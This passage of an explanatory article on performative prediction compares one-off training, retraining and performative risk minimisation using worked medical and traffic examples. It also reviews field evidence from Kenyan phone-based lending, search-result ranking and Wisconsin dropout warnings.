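| Any positive value | One-off training and retraining | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |
| 0.2 | PRM | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.2393 |
| 0.3 | PRM | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | PRM | 80% | 68% | 0.2320 |
| 0.5 | PRM | 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |
| −0.3 | One-off training | 60% | 54% | 0.2520 |
| −0.3 | Retraining, long run | 55.4% | 55.4% | 0.2471 |
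| −0.3 | PRM | 54.4% | 55.7% | 0.2469 |

With self-fulfilling feedback, PRM has side effects, and its mean shift grows with α. The methods that ignore the shift have none, but this depends on the response formula, in which a forecast equal to the base rate leaves that rate unchanged. In the biased coin example, one-off training and retraining also move the outcomes, though less than PRM does.

With self-negating feedback, one-off training has the largest bias and the largest shift. Retraining eventually has no bias, but its shift is slightly larger than PRM's. A larger shift can be welcome. For example, if the outcome is whether road A is less busy than road B, a rate closer to 50% means traffic is more evenly divided.

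### When the side effects grow or shrink

PRM exaggerates more when outcomes persist, because shifting today's outcomes also makes later ones easier to predict. Suppose α = 0.2, half of s comes from the previous round's rate, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. In the long run, PRM forecasts 68.8% and the actual rate is 62.9%, compared with 63.3% and 60.7% without persistence.

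PRM can have smaller side effects than one-off training under self-fulfilling feedback if the rate was already changing. Suppose the rate is moving back towards 50% and would cover half the distance in the next round. Because one-off training forecasts the old rate, PRM has the smaller bias and shift as long as α is below ⅓.

Self-negating feedback can produce large side effects when the forecaster updates faster than people react, so that each forecast is tested against traffic shaped by the previous one. In the road example with a base rate of 60% and α = −0.7, PRM alternates between forecasting with certainty that A will be quieter and that B will be. Drivers crowd onto whichever road it has just recommended, so the next forecast recommends the other. The chance that A is quieter swings between 18% and 88%. Retraining would settle near an even split, with a loss of 0.25. PRM's average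 loss is lower, at 0.15, because its forecasts cause traffic jams that it can predict.

These results assume the forecaster knows the base rate and the response. If only the base rate is unknown, Tsoy and colleagues replace s with a sample average. For the drug with α = 0.3, their loss formulas imply that PRM needs about 90 patients to beat one-off training on average, because dividing by 1 − 2α magnifies sampling error. With self-negating feedback, PRM has the lower expected loss at any sample size.

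They also simulated a forecaster that had to learn the response. It issued forecasts of 0% and 100% at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the results, and then issued the forecasts that were optimal under that estimate. The forecasts soon settled near the values the theory predicts, including the bias. Such experiments can also affect patients. With the simulation's base rate of 70% and α = 0.15, a single forecast of 0% would lower the cure rate to 59.5% if outcomes did not persist.

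### The case for putting outcomes in the loss

A defender of PRM can reply that these examples use the wrong loss. Performative risk is defined for any loss, including one that counts illness as well as error. Miller and colleagues write that the loss "must balance predictive accuracy with any externalities" of the classifier's influence. Their example is a lender that wants to predict defaults accurately and keep the default rate low.

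They propose adding a penalty for undesirable outcomes that depends on the data but not on θ. Like the extra term in the shop's loss, it affects only the model from PRM, not those from one-off training and retraining. If the penalty is convex in the data, their guarantee that performative risk is convex for location-scale families still holds.

The defender can add that ignoring a model's influence doesn't prevent harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with a low predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they have the worst prospects, although they benefit from it most.

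In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% survive either way. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 55%. Survival in the fast-growing group therefore falls to 20%. The retrained model predicts this new rate, so those patients remain untreated. The average squared error falls from 0.245 to 0.20, while overall survival falls from 55% to 40%.

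The usual test of ranking would not reveal the harm either. The chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.55 to 0.71. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a beneficial model can instead rank patients worse after deployment, because treatment has helped those at highest risk.

### Does an outcome term change the winner?

In the placebo example at full strength, suppose the loss counts each patient who gets worse w times as much as a wrong prediction. PRM with this loss predicts progression only when the base probability exceeds w/(1 + w), while one-off training and retraining keep their cut-off of ½. The table gives the average total loss per patient.

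| Cost of progression, w | One-off training and retraining | PRM for accuracy alone | PRM with the outcome term | Patients who get worse under PRM with the outcome term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| ⅓ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.750 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 2.625 | 4 | 2.400 | 52% |

Including the outcome term in the loss changes the ranking. Once w exceeds ⅓, PRM for accuracy alone goes from best to worst. No method can do better than PRM with the full loss, but at w = 1 it makes the same predictions as one-off training. In the readmission example, PRM with the full loss starts to warn the patient when a readmission is weighted more than a third as heavily as a wrong prediction.

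### What the developer would have to know

The reply works only if the developer knows how predictions change outcomes. A developer who adds a penalty for progression but assumes there is no placebo effect will still use a cut-off of ½, however large w is, because under that assumption the predictions do not affect anyone's health.

Estimating this influence is a causal problem. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) distinguishes how people's outcomes change when a model is first deployed from how they change when it is replaced with a retrained one, and examines when data can identify each effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

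A trial cannot determine w, which is a judgement about how much a patient's health matters relative to a correct prediction. Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes a "performative omnipredictor", a single predictor that supports near-optimal decisions for many different losses, so the developer can postpone that judgement. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) similarly estimates the outcome that would follow each possible prediction. In its experiments, choosing the prediction most likely to come true could greatly raise accuracy, but other decision rules gave very different results.

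Valuing outcomes can also make a forecast less honest. For the drug with a base cure rate of 60% and α = 0.3, suppose each cure is worth 1 on the scale of the squared error. The optimal forecast then rises from 67.5% to 100%, while only 72% of patients recover. More patients benefit, but the forecast is now 28 points too high instead of 5. A developer who doesn't want to mislead patients needs to add a term for honesty or limit the bias.

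Another approach is to predict the risk under a specified decision, rather than use one number both to describe the risk and to influence it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that models should predict such counterfactual outcomes. For the hospital patient, the useful figures are the 70% risk without preventive care and the 10% risk with it. One-off training can estimate the 70% risk from base data if the patients in that data did not receive the care. Retraining on patients who did receive it would replace 70% with 10% and could lead the hospital to withdraw the care that lowered the risk.

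## Evidence from deployed systems

None of the field studies below compares one-off training, retraining and PRM on the same system. The closest, an experiment in Kenya, tested a form of PRM against standard training in the field but compared them with retraining only in simulations. Two other studies measure how people respond to a deployed system but don't compare training methods.

The credit and Folktables tests by Kirev and colleagues and the job-seeker illustration by Rodemann and colleagues used real records, but they are not field studies.

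### Phone users in Kenya

Some lenders in developing countries score applicants by how they use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) imitated such a lender using a smartphone app with 1,557 people. They first offered randomly assigned payments for particular actions, such as making more calls, and used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change.

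They then trained two kinds of rule to predict traits such as income. They fitted the standard rule as if behaviour would stay the same, as in one-off training. They fitted the "strategy-robust" rule to minimise the expected error after people had responded, so it is PRM with a fitted formula. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

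The researchers also varied whether participants saw the rule's formula. This controls the strength of feedback, because people cannot aim accurately at a rule they do not know. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants who did not see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

Revealing the formula reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for the standard rules and about 8% for the robust ones. The advantage of PRM over one-off training therefore grew as feedback got stronger, as it did in most of the simulations.

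An appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest version of the study, also tests a robust rule based on inaccurate cost estimates. Survey answers implied that sending an extra text was more than 100 times as costly as the experiment had found. The table gives each rule's typical error in dollars (root mean squared error), as predicted by the behaviour model fitted to the experiment.

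| Trait | Rule | Error if the formula is secret | Error if it is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | 3.572 | 3.876 |
| Income | Robust, survey costs | 3.577 | 3.644 |
| Income | Robust, measured costs | 3.584 | 3.591 |
| Intelligence | Standard | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Intelligence | Robust, survey costs | 4.982 | 4.989 |
| Intelligence | Robust, measured costs | 4.973 | 4.975 |

When the formula is public, the survey-based rule for predicting income keeps about 80% of the robust rule's advantage over the standard rule. For predicting intelligence, where feedback adds little error, the survey-based rule is no better than the standard rule. These predictions favour the rule with measured costs, because the same behaviour model was used to design that rule and to evaluate it.

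Björkegren and colleagues use the term "industry approach" for periodically retraining a model while keeping its rule secret. In their simulations, this approach could perform poorly and converge slowly or not at all, but they did not test it on the participants.

The fitted response gives an estimate of ε. Each behaviour shifts by the payment per action divided by its estimated cost, apart from an adjustment for how good a person is at gaming the rule. One extra cent per action brings about 29 more outgoing texts a week, but only 2 more outgoing calls. The behaviour that is easiest to change determines ε, so ε is about 29 for a rule that uses outgoing texts and about 2 for a rule that uses outgoing calls alone. These values depend on the unit of measurement, and counting texts in tens would reduce 29 to 0.29. A single ε also doesn't capture how widely responses varied between people, even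 when they saw the formula.

### The order of search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine's ranking affects clicks. They built a browser extension that 85 people used during their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension either left the page alone or made a randomly chosen change, such as swapping the first two results. The experiment produced 45,625 usable clicks, 99% of them on Google.

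Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, moving it down one place and adding advertisements and boxes cut its clicks by 66%. The participants were a convenience sample, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in UK data.

A result that the engine ranks first gets more clicks because of its position, so the feedback is strongly self-fulfilling. In every order tested, the result shown first received the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to stable. An engine that retrained on raw clicks would tend to keep whichever result it had already put first. But Google's usual first result attracted more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did there,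 so the rankings were not equally good, and retraining on clicks alone could leave a worse one in place.

The experiment measures performative power, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define as a firm's ability to change people's data through a given set of actions. Performative power does not translate directly into ε. A tiny parameter change can swap two results with nearly equal scores and move 19% of the clicks, so an ordinary ranking may have no finite ε.

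The effect of result order on clicks can be converted into a lower bound on ε if the engine randomises the order of the first two results. Suppose its only parameter is the share of searches in which it shows the usual first result on top, and it swaps the first two results in the rest. Raising that share from 0 to 1 moves at least 19% of the clicks. If moving a click from one result to another counts as a distance of 1, ε is at least 0.19. Whether retraining would converge also depends on the loss.

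Even measures of performative power can be hard to compare. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses an earlier observational study in which moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, about a fortieth of the 0.19 added in the browser experiment. Relative to the click rate in second place, however, the increase was 21% in the advertising study and 79% in the browser experiment, less than a fourfold difference.

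### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin has used an early warning system to predict which pupils will fail to graduate from high school on time. It labels their risk low, moderate or high, and the state advises schools to help the high-risk group first. A useful warning should therefore make its own prediction less likely to come true, because it leads schools to help the pupil.

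Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* by comparing pupils whose scores fell just above or below a cut-off. These pupils are very similar, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would suggest that the label affected graduation. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that point.

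| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both estimates suggest self-negating feedback, but both are also consistent with no effect. A second test, which checked whether adding the scores to the pupils' other features improved predictions of graduation, was also inconclusive.

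The estimates give a rough ε. About 6% of pupils get the moderate label, which applies when their predicted chance of graduating is within about 0.03 of 0.785. If scores are evenly spread in this region, lowering every score by 0.01 would move about 1% of pupils from moderate to high and another 1% from low to moderate. Based on the estimated effects, the graduation rate would then rise by about 0.07 percentage points. For a model whose only parameter shifts all the scores equally, ε is therefore about 0.07, or 0.19 at the upper ends of both intervals. This is far below 1, the convergence threshold in the shifting-average example. The calculation leaves out any effect of the scores themselves, which schools can also see.

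The system consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, it predicted around 35% for White pupils and around 60% for non-White pupils. Warnings that help prevent the outcome they predict could cause errors in this direction, but these gaps of 20 to 45 points are much larger than the estimated effect of a label, so most of the error probably has another cause. Estimating feedback from prediction errors alone would have made it look much stronger.

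The state retrains each year by fitting new models to the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes are known. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so a model's effects take about five years to enter the training data. No comparison group kept the original model, so the study cannot show whether retraining helped.

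### Comparing outcomes with and without a model

Wisconsin's cut-offs created a natural experiment, but many systems don't provide one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* instead estimates what would have happened without the model, using records of what the model's users did.

The hospital patients in the previous section have a 70% risk of readmission without preventive care and a 10% risk with it. Suppose 90% of them get the care while the model is running.

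1. The hospital estimates the readmission rates with and without care from current records, which gives 10% and 70%.
2. It asks doctors what they would do before showing them the prediction. Suppose they would give the care to 20% of these patients.
3. It averages the two rates using that share: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%.

The actual readmission rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%, so deploying the model has cut it by 42 percentage points.

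This works only if the model affects readmission solely through the recorded care. The records must also include any other factor that influences both the doctors' choices and readmission. If doctors treat the sickest patients for reasons they don't record, the untreated patients will be healthier than average, and the 70% estimate will be too low.

The hospital also needs data on both treated and untreated patients of every relevant kind. In the paper's simulated example, everyone above a risk cut-off is treated while the model is running, so the data contain no untreated high-risk patients, and the estimate depends on extending a fitted curve to them.

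If the hospital uses old records for comparison, drift unrelated to the model can distort the result. Readmissions might have fallen anyway because of a mild flu season, and the hospital would wrongly credit the model. The hospital can avoid this problem by asking doctors during deployment what treatment they intend to give, because all the data then come from the same period.

An ordinary refit would lower the predicted risk to 16%, while a refit corrected with the same calculation would return 58% again. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call a model of undisturbed outcomes stable in the sense that a corrected refit reproduces it. They state this result for warnings that prompt an action with a known remaining risk, when users act whenever the predicted risk exceeds that remaining risk. Such a model is not a stable point as defined earlier, because an ordinary refit would change it.

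This model doesn't minimise performative risk either, but in their setting it leads to the fewest bad outcomes with no unnecessary action. One-off training on data from before deployment would then lead to better outcomes than ordinary retraining, and to the same outcomes as corrected retraining. In their simulation, the first model cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to 3%, and an ordinary refit raised it by 47 percentage points.

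### Detecting drift that the model causes

A developer may not know whether a model affects its data at all. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test called CheckerBoard:

1. Split the range of one feature into bands and predict 1 and 0 in alternate bands, whatever the real model would predict.
2. Swap the predictions after a fixed number of records, and keep swapping.
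3. Compare the start and end of each period to see whether the cases that the pattern classified correctly have become more or less common.

Ordinary drift is unlikely to follow the swaps, but it can by chance. If a cluster of cases moves from one band to another during a period, the test may falsely detect feedback or miss feedback that exists. In simulations without feedback, between 0% and 20% of runs gave a false detection, although the significance level was 1%.

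The test also misses an effect that appears at once and then stays constant, because such an effect leaves no difference between the start and end of a period. It works poorly once the data have settled around the deployed model. A detection shows that feedback exists but does not measure its ε.

Ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. A detector that monitors the error rate missed all the simulated self-fulfilling feedback, because that feedback does not raise the error rate. Another, which monitors the features, often detected the change but could not attribute it to the model.

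Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial effects to real records. The CheckerBoard method detected nearly all the effects except the weakest in loan and water-quality data. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify for patients or loan applicants.

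### What a head-to-head trial would need

A direct comparison would need at least three randomly assigned groups. The first would keep its original model, the second would retrain on its own data in every round, and the third would estimate the response and use PRM. A fourth group without a model would help reveal ordinary drift.

The groups would have to be separate, or one group's model would change another's training data. A navigation company might assign whole cities, and an education department whole schools. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe an earlier trial that assigned whole schools, 73 of them with about 38,000 students, but it compared having a warning system with not having one. Randomising individual searches, as in the browser experiment, can measure the response to a ranking but not the long-term results of retraining.

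The trial would also need several rounds, since a single refit could fall at a good or bad point in a cycle. Each round must be long enough for people to react and for their outcomes to become known. This took a week in the Kenyan experiment, but at Wisconsin's pace four rounds would take about 20 years.

To test whether the ranking of the methods changes with the strength of feedback, the researchers would have to vary that strength within each group. They could do this by showing the formula to only some participants, as in Kenya. They should also count the losses from the exploratory models that PRM needs. Poor models can end a trial. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that a Bing experiment cited in the European Commission's case stopped after one week because the quality of the results had fallen.

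A trial could need far more people to distinguish PERM from retraining than to distinguish retraining from one-off training. In the simplified Folktables calculation at a = 0.7, the errors were 40.4% for one-off training, 34.4% after two refits and 33.5% for PERM. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the calculated size, a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to distinguish one-off training from retraining, and about 43,000 per group to distinguish retraining from PERM. Both figures assume that people's outcomes are independent, so a trial that assigned whole schools or cities to groups would usually need more people.
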